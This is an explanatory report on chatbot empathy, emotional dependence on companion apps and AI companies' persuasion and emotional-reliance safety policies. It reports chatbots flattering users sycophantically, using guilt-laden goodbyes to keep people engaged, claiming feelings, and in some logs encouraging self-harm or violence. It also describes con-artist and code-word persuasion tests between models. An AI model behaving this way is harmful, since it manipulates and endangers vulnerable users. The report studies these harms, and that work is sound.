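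Part of this argument is about what empathy is, which no experiment can settle. But researchers can test the claim about medical benefits by checking whether patients improve. Therabot's patients improved and reported a bond with the program, though it felt nothing. The trial had no group of patients seeing human therapists, so it cannot show whether real concern would have helped more.

Inzlicht and colleagues, who judge empathy by its effect on the recipient, think a chatbot has some advantages over a person because it does not tire or avoid painful conversations and is available at any hour. Most people who would use one do not have a devoted friend to turn to instead. Dartmouth researchers estimate that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

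Another reply, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, objects that Perry makes the value of empathy depend on the recipient's attitude. It argues that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it, and that therapy does not become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. The therapy example is good, but the parent is a poor comparison with a chatbot. A parent's empathy is valuable even to a sceptical child presumably because the parent really cares.

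The same reply suggests that attitudes to AI could change, and mentions an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that an algorithm had a caring motive. Describing an AI this way can make people warm to it. But if the AI has no motives, its benefits then depend partly on a false belief, and deliberately giving people false beliefs to change how they respond is a common form of manipulation.

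The two sides disagree most about what empathy is for. Desmond Ong, another psychologist whom the Association for Psychological Science interviewed, says that empathy between people builds a relationship that either of them can call on later. A chatbot never needs anything in return. It can provide empathy if the purpose is to help someone through a bad night, but not if the purpose is to create obligations between people. Someone who accepts both points could still worry that people who often turn to chatbots for comfort will end up with fewer friends to call.

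Inzlicht and Perry, who no longer disagree much about the data, have since written a review with Ong and Amit Goldenberg. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) concludes that AI's language scores higher for empathy than people's, that readers score it lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and that people still prefer human empathy.

### Do people move the line?

A sceptic could call the authenticity claim a retreat, since people first said that machines could not comfort anyone, and decided that comfort without feeling did not count only once machines could. Some evidence supports a shift of this kind. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human after learning about advances in AI. The Association for Psychological Science now lists physical presence and shared vulnerability among the parts of empathy that remain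 uniquely human. Frey and Osborne similarly gave up most of their social bottleneck but kept face-to-face contact.

Santoro and Monin's finding is about what people think makes them human. It does not show that anyone changed their mind about what machines can do, or that researchers rank risks differently as a result. Many advocates of the authenticity claim had no need to change their position. Geoffrey Jefferson made the claim in 1949, before any machine could hold a conversation, and Turkle made it while describing how strongly people respond to robots.

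The debate can also shift without anyone changing their mind. As evidence against the capability claim builds up, its supporters can stop making it, and the only people still arguing that empathy is uniquely human are those who always used the word to mean feeling. Finding out which happened would require surveying the same people more than once, and the family doctors surveyed in 2018 would be a good group to start with.

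### How the authenticity claim can hide a risk or name it

The authenticity claim matters for the three risks because of the conclusions people draw from it. The nursing student who thought AI could not bond with patients used a claim about machines to predict how patients would behave, and the Therabot trial contradicts that prediction. Someone who reasons this way can admit that chatbots write lovely messages and still see no danger of dependence, so the capability claim persists as a claim about authenticity.

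In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) also write that empathy is "likely a uniquely human trait", and that a system which imitates it is pretending to be human. They expect the imitation to work on users, and they warn against its effects.

Curry and Cercas Curry start their argument from what emotions do for people. Someone who gets angry when a boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender recognises an injustice through that anger, and may complain because of it. A chatbot that soothes the anger removes the reason to act and leaves the injustice in place, so they call it an "emotional pacifier". Encouraging pleasant feelings can also go wrong, as when someone is proud of a nephew's marks in maths and the nephew cheated. A friend decides whether to calm someone down or encourage the feeling based on the situation and the person's character. A chatbot also cannot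 be responsible for the result of getting this wrong, as a friend would be.

They wrote that no AI system could correctly identify a user's emotions, but models now outscore people on written tests of that skill. They also argued that a machine with that ability would still have to decide which feelings to encourage, and that developers wanted empathetic chatbots largely to keep users engaged. This objection becomes more serious as the machines improve, because a system that identifies emotions more accurately can calm or anger people more effectively.

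The strict conclusion, that regulating users' emotions has no place in conversational AI, is harder to defend. Curry and Cercas Curry allow that validating feelings may help in psychotherapy or teaching, and Therabot's results support this exception. They also noted that models like ChatGPT might produce empathetic replies that nobody had designed, and asked developers to guard against those too. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, was an example.

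## Emotional dependence on companion chatbots, 2017 to 2026

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, years before anyone compared GPT-4 with crisis volunteers. Some users talked with it every day and thought of it as a friend. By January 2018 it had more than 100 million users, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), and its longest single conversation had run to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours.

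The engineers behind XiaoIce wanted people to become attached to it. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) call it "an AI companion with which users form long-term, emotional connections". They judged it by the average number of turns in a conversation, measured over one to six months so that tricks that annoyed people would not raise the score. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns. They also counted 660 million "active" users, by which they meant subscribers.

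"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" includes excerpts from one man's conversations to illustrate how a bond forms. On the first day he asked what XiaoIce could do. Two weeks later they were discussing comics. After about nine weeks, a woman turned him down and he went to XiaoIce to talk about it. Microsoft picked this user, so his case illustrates what the engineers hoped for and isn't evidence of what usually happened.

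XiaoIce began as a program that looked up suitable replies in a database, and its builders gradually added machine learning. Large numbers of people became attached to chatbots well before today's strongest models existed. By 2018 this attachment was strong evidence that people would bond with software, though it didn't prove that XiaoIce could bond with people as well as a friend could.

### From companion apps to general assistants

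Users of Replika, an American app that advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares", were already discussing it on Reddit in 2017. Subscribers can choose whether it is their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and roughly half of users choose a romantic relationship. The company reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Character.AI offers millions of characters to talk to. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) put Character.AI's active users at 28 million and Replika's at 2.5 million. The gap between Replika's two figures suggests that many people try a companion chatbot and then stop using it.

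Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort during the previous year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few had used a product designed for companionship.

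In American surveys compiled in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship. Figures for American teenagers vary much more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* cites a Pew finding that 12% turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, while another survey found that 52% regularly use AI for companionship. The surveys probably differ because "companionship" can include joking with a chatbot out of boredom, and none of them measures dependence.

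### What Replika's users lost in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual material. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted with users now answered "let's change the subject". Many users felt that a partner had rejected them, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

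De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023, before and after the app removed erotic role-play. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721. The removal is the likely cause, because the share of negative posts did not jump in the same weeks of 2022 or after an unrelated update in June 2023. In late March 2023, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

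Distress was visible on the forums, but people who post about an app are not typical users, and mental health came up in fewer than 1% of posts. The surveys in the same paper have a similar weakness. In one, 101 people from Replika forums rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, though below a close family member. In another, which the company's chief executive helped to circulate, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses on a scale from 0 to 100. Losing Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75.

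An experiment then tested whether a change in personality causes this reaction by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 among people who imagined their companion staying the same and 51 among those who imagined it turning cold. The average was 39 when people imagined the cold version but had the option of restoring the old one. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the imagined change, but the experiment measured only what people predicted they would feel.

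The episode showed that these relationships were hard to give up, which is half of the definition of emotional dependence, and that one company could end thousands of them in a day. Mourning alone does not establish dependence, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, users protested again. The protests show that people can become attached to a general assistant, although they don't show how many did. A regulator or researcher who watches only companion apps will therefore miss people at risk.

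### How a chatbot becomes hard to leave

The first factor is constant availability. One XiaoIce user told the chatbot that it always replied within seconds, and it answered that it would do anything for him. Friends can't always be available, because they sleep, work and have troubles of their own.

People then begin to confide. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and their comfort was high even with deliberately cold chatbots. Confiding also creates a sense of obligation. The XiaoIce user who had told the chatbot his secrets said it should now tell him its own. Fogg and Nass had tested the same rule of returning favours with colour charts.

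Some Replika users felt responsible for the chatbot. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021. Users believed that Replika had needs and feelings they had to attend to, and some had told it things they had never told a person. Turkle had described the same pattern with the Tamagotchi and the robot seal.

There is only weak evidence that memory strengthens people's attachment to a chatbot, though there are reasons to expect it to. Users don't have to explain a divorce again to a chatbot that has a record of it, and they would have to start over with a rival product. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could read their earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed, but the added memory had almost no effect on their attachment. Participants also felt that warm models knew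 them personally, even when the models had no memory. The four-week study may have been too short for a shared history to matter.

Sycophancy gives people a reason to come back. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than other people did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

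In the same research, 75% of people who got a critical reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who got a flattering one. In a separate experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

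These effects are causal because participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots. But the "dependence" in the paper's title means trust and an intention to return after one session, which is much less than emotional dependence. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may be because criticism put people off. The finding about quarrels is more worrying. People who apologise less may lose friends and then rely more on a chatbot that agrees with them. No one has followed people for long enough to see whether this happens.

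Some companions also make it awkward to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to keep the conversation going, for instance by asking "You're leaving already?" or hinting that it had a secret to share. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

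People stayed in the conversation out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Appeals to guilt are manipulation in the sense used here, because guilt gives nobody a reason to keep talking. The appeals also made people more inclined to quit the app, so they may prolong a conversation but lead people to stop using the app sooner.

The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their companies have a motive to design the appeals. Testing an app from outside can't reveal whether a designer asked for them or the model learned them in training. Under Fogg's definition, only the designed appeals would count as persuasion.

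### Two trials that lasted a month

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial of how regular chatbot use affects people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

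The differences between the groups were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a five-point scale). Both voices led to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded among people who talked for longer. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which the voices increased, so they are less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

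The most quoted finding from this trial is that heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more without either causing the other. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway because of holidays or the season.

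Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely. They found a pattern of numbers that made a model warm and eager to bond when added to its internal activity, and formal and distant when subtracted. They could set the strength anywhere from −1 to +1. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

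| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |

People enjoyed the conversations less even as their attachment grew. In the first session they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction a person can want something without liking it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. By the study's estimate, one more person joins that group for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

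After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who talked about their feelings ended up with marginally worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best causal evidence so far that a chatbot's warmth produces attachment, but it isn't evidence of harm on the scale of an addiction. The researchers sorted participants by trends in their ratings and did not diagnose them. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Their social lives did not measurably suffer, so of the two parts of emotional dependence, difficulty giving the chatbot up and harm from using it, the trial supports the first much better.

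Attachment was highest at a warmth of about +0.5 and fell above that because people found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, and models had grown warmer since 2023. Companies often train models on ratings of single conversations. These ratings favour warmth, which people enjoy most in the first session and less a month later.

Other studies have found benefits. In earlier work by De Freitas and others, people who talked to an AI companion felt less lonely, apparently because they felt heard. One of these studies asked participants to talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day, but it lasted only a week. Some Replika users have also reported fewer suicidal thoughts, although such surveys have no comparison group and leave out people who stopped using the app. A companion may relieve loneliness on the day it is used without reducing it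 over a month, so a lonely person could have good reason to open the app and still be just as lonely a year later.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The trials recruited the general public and monitored participants, so they provide little evidence about the worst cases. To study those cases directly, Moore and colleagues collected chat logs between September 2025 and January 2026 from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message, and its labels matched those of human judges about 78% of the time.

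More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were very important, which is dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion, such as the belief that he has discovered faster-than-light travel. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings. If a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. Many users feared that the company would erase their chatbot and devised coded messages to carry its personality into a new conversation.

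After a romantic message, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This correlation could mean that romance keeps people talking or that people who are already absorbed become romantic, and Moore and colleagues accept both explanations as possible. The sample also can't show how common delusions are, because the researchers left out logs that contained none.

In conversations between 19 users and chatbots, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users wrote about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide. The figures on the chatbots' replies do not depend on any inference about causes.

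The death of Sewell Setzer III was one of two that made the subject widely known. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that Character.AI had designed a product that drew him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

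Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. Such lawsuits can reveal what a chatbot wrote and what a company knew. It is much harder to establish that someone would have lived without the chatbot, because people in despair are also more likely to confide in one. Psychiatrists' case notes raise the same difficulty. A review of many such notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but the notes cannot confirm that it did.

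### Who was studying these harms

XiaoIce's builders were the first to see the risk of dependence on a large scale. By 2019 Zhou and colleagues had written that XiaoIce's perfect personality could give people unrealistic expectations, and that they "might become addicted" as a result. They asked whether a user should stay in control if she was cutting herself off from everyone else, and described a feature that could make people take a break. In the same passage they wrote that XiaoIce "can never replace a human companion". They held a version of the belief that empathy is uniquely human, but warned that some users might act as if it were false.

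Research outside the companies came later and from scattered fields. Replika users described dependence from 2017, and Laestadius and colleagues published their analysis in 2022. News outlets reported delusions in 2025, and Moore and colleagues published their logs in March 2026. De Freitas, who studied the 2023 change and the manipulative goodbyes, works in marketing.

People concerned with AI safety mostly focused on other risks. In 2021 Kokotajlo was still unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal, although XiaoIce already had hundreds of millions of subscribers. The trials by Fang and by Kirk, which involved OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did not appear until 2025.

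Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that the usual safety tests were bound to miss harms such as emotional dependence because they check one reply at a time, whereas dependence builds over weeks of replies that each look harmless. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, likewise calls for long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs do not capture.

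That explains why routine testing failed, but not why nobody ran a month-long trial sooner. Bickmore and Picard had run one with an exercise coach two decades earlier, and XiaoIce was available from 2014. Microsoft could have asked a random sample of its users whether they were seeing less of their friends. Its engineers' main published measures of success were how many people used XiaoIce and how long they kept talking.

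## AI companies' safety rules on persuasion and emotional reliance, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put persuasion on a short list of dangers that could stop the company from releasing a model. It was one of the first safety frameworks, documents in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and they are useful evidence because they show which risks the companies put first and sometimes why.

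### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It measured persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace. Strong persuasion by people is rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost.

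| Level | What the model can match or do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Campaigns and scammers gain a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
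| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. If the model still scored critical, the company had to stop developing it.

OpenAI could not have written this scale if it held the capability claim, because the Medium level describes a machine that persuades as well as an ordinary person and the higher levels describe machines that do much better. The category also covered deception and social engineering, but not emotional dependence. The term "country-wide change agent" is so vague that it is hard to say what test result would have counted as one, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

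### How OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its August 2024 report on that model's risks, describes tests of whether articles and chatbot conversations changed people's minds on political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, just enough for a medium rating. The voice version was rated low. Among more than 3,800 people, its conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and almost none of the effect remained a week later. GPT-4o scored low in every other risk category, so its persuasion rating made it a medium-risk model overall.

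OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports four different tests:

- **ChangeMyView.** On the Reddit forum of this name, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had models answer old posts, then asked human graders to score the models' replies and real users' replies from 1 to 5.
- **Political writing.** People compared two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one.
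- **MakeMePay.** One model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another model, which has been told it just received $100.
- **MakeMeSay.** One model tries to get another to say a code word without making it suspicious.

In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, a reply from o1 had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI concluded that o1 persuaded at a human level but did not outperform the best writers, and rated its persuasion risk as medium. But the graders were bystanders, as in the early comparisons of doctors with ChatGPT, and had no reason to resist the arguments.

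GPT-4o played the victim in both games, so neither involved people. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published about two months before OpenAI dropped the category, lists these games as its only persuasion tests. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, compared with 27% for o1 in the earlier report. It often succeeded by asking for just $2 or $3, so it raised less money in total than another OpenAI model. GPT-4.5 also won the code-word game 72% of the time. Tricking GPT-4o may not be much like tricking a person, who can hang up or ask a friend for advice.

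OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 another medium rating, and gave its research agent the same rating in the *Deep research System Card* (2025). In the GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had caught often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". Barnes had made much the same point about time in 2021, but none of OpenAI's tests measured its effect.

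### Why OpenAI dropped the category

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Persuasion was no longer on the main list. It was not on a new list of "research categories" either, which OpenAI created for risks that needed more study. To get onto the main list, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm.
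2. **Measurable.** Tests can track the capability closely.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but did not specify which criteria they failed. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing where AI content comes from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that remained: restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations, and the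 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Some social engineering also stayed on the research list, in a category for models that can carry out a long attack without human direction.

OpenAI's written reasons for leaving out persuasion were about how bad the harm would be and who should prevent it. They did not include doubt that AI could persuade people. OpenAI had found one model after another about as persuasive as ordinary people, and its own graders had rated o1 more persuasive than most. Written reasons for leaving out a risk are rare, and these may be incomplete. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was mainly chasing revenue.

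The severity criterion alone excludes many harms. Even if AI doubled the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2024, the extra loss would be less than a tenth of $200 billion. A chatbot that made a million people lonelier might not count, since the definition lists only deaths, grave injuries and money. A high threshold makes sense for rules about catastrophes, but risks below it need separate rules.

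Some critics objected to that bar. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children", even if it does not threaten society. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their systems got closer to posing them. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation defended the change because he thought OpenAI could handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, since such persuasion is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than helping someone build a weapon.

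His point about testing is good, because the two games reveal little about people. But terms of service help only when a user breaks them, not when the company's own chatbot influences people in a way nobody asked for.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that only the fifth criterion could exclude persuasion. He seems to have overlooked severity. His objection to the fifth is that persuasion may be impossible to undo because the people it has affected no longer want to undo it. A model at the old critical level could convince its users, and perhaps its testers, that it was not dangerous.

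Trials with current models partly support OpenAI on this point. The opinion changes they produced mostly faded within months, and a correction could reverse a belief in a conspiracy theory. But these trials involved short conversations with models well below the critical level, so they can't rule out what Mowshowitz describes. Some actions are also hard to undo once a person's opinion changes back. A vote still counts, and a bank rarely returns money that a customer willingly sent to a thief.

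### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic did

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote about persuasion well before the company's safety framework covered it. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues analysed how AI systems manipulate people and how developers could reduce the harm. Another group at the company published a study of the ethics of AI assistants, which discussed how assistants influence users and the relationships people might form with them. Yet the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024), covered only autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

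That changed in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google's framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new version added a category called "harmful manipulation", for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. OpenAI had removed its own persuasion category five months earlier. Both companies had published work that took machine persuasion seriously, but they disagreed about whether it belonged in rules for severe risks.

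Google DeepMind (2026) calls the new threshold exploratory and says it concerns capabilities someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. The April 2026 version kept the threshold, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists it among the misuse risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Because a misuse risk depends on someone misusing the model, the threshold, like the intent claim, does not clearly cover unplanned influence.

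Google DeepMind's experiments cover more than its threshold does, measuring both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Researchers first record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one talks to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, and one talks to a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again and give people a chance to act on them. Comparing the two AI groups matters most for unplanned influence, because it can show whether a model manipulates people without being told to.

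Anthropic measured persuasion but set no safety threshold for it. In an experiment it published in April 2024, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model at the time, changed their ratings about as much as arguments by people did. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it made no commitments about them because it thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough.

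### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

Ten days after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had urged people towards impulsive actions as well as flattering them, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

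Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers had told OpenAI the model seemed "slightly off", but the company released the update anyway. In its first statement, reposted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the later trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over a month, which suggests why focusing on short-term feedback is a problem.

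Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The category's tests gave a model a goal, such as getting $100 out of someone, and measured how well it did. Models can be sycophantic without being asked, so GPT-4o could have stayed at medium risk for persuasion while flattering everyone who used it. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should test a model's personality as carefully as any other safety risk.

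### Testing for emotional reliance

OpenAI had known for some time that people might become attached to its models. During early tests of GPT-4o's voice, some users said things to it like "This is our last day together". The *GPT-4o System Card* reported this in August 2024 and warned that people might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It said that OpenAI intended to study emotional reliance further, and the company did so in the month-long trial it ran with MIT. But the trial was not a test that new models had to pass before release.

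OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing on 27 October 2025, fourteen months after that warning. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This report's definition of emotional dependence is similar but also requires that the attachment be hard to give up.

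OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI said that a system for finding rare cases has to accept some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, false alarms would make up 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, or two thirds of the total. But the system can only detect attachment that shows up in conversations, so it may miss someone who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it to ChatGPT.

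To test its models, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance. Another language model judged whether each reply followed OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. It also used the same written guidelines to train the new model and to track its progress. Unacceptable replies fell by 95% by the automated score. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is still a clear improvement, though the two comparisons used different older models. The clinicians agreed with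 one another only 71% to 77% of the time on these sensitive topics, so a score of 97.6% is less exact than it seems.

In one of OpenAI's example conversations, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT says that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people. A therapist might well ask the same thing, but the question also gives the user a reason to keep talking to ChatGPT.

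By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing longer conversations, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on an update to ChatGPT, states that 96.1% of replies from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the version of ChatGPT it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically significant.

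Even a high score per reply can leave many conversations with a lapse. If each reply independently has a 96.1% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are acceptable is $0.961^{20}$, or about 45%, so more than half of such conversations would contain at least one bad reply. At 98.9%, about one in five would. Lapses probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share with a bad reply lower than these estimates. OpenAI also chose hard cases that don't represent normal use.

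These simulations partly address the complaint by Ifländer and colleagues that safety tests check one reply at a time. But a simulated user can't become dependent, so the tests measure the model's behavior rather than its effect on people. In the trial with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. Tests made of emotional conversations may therefore miss people who become dependent while using the model for practical tasks.

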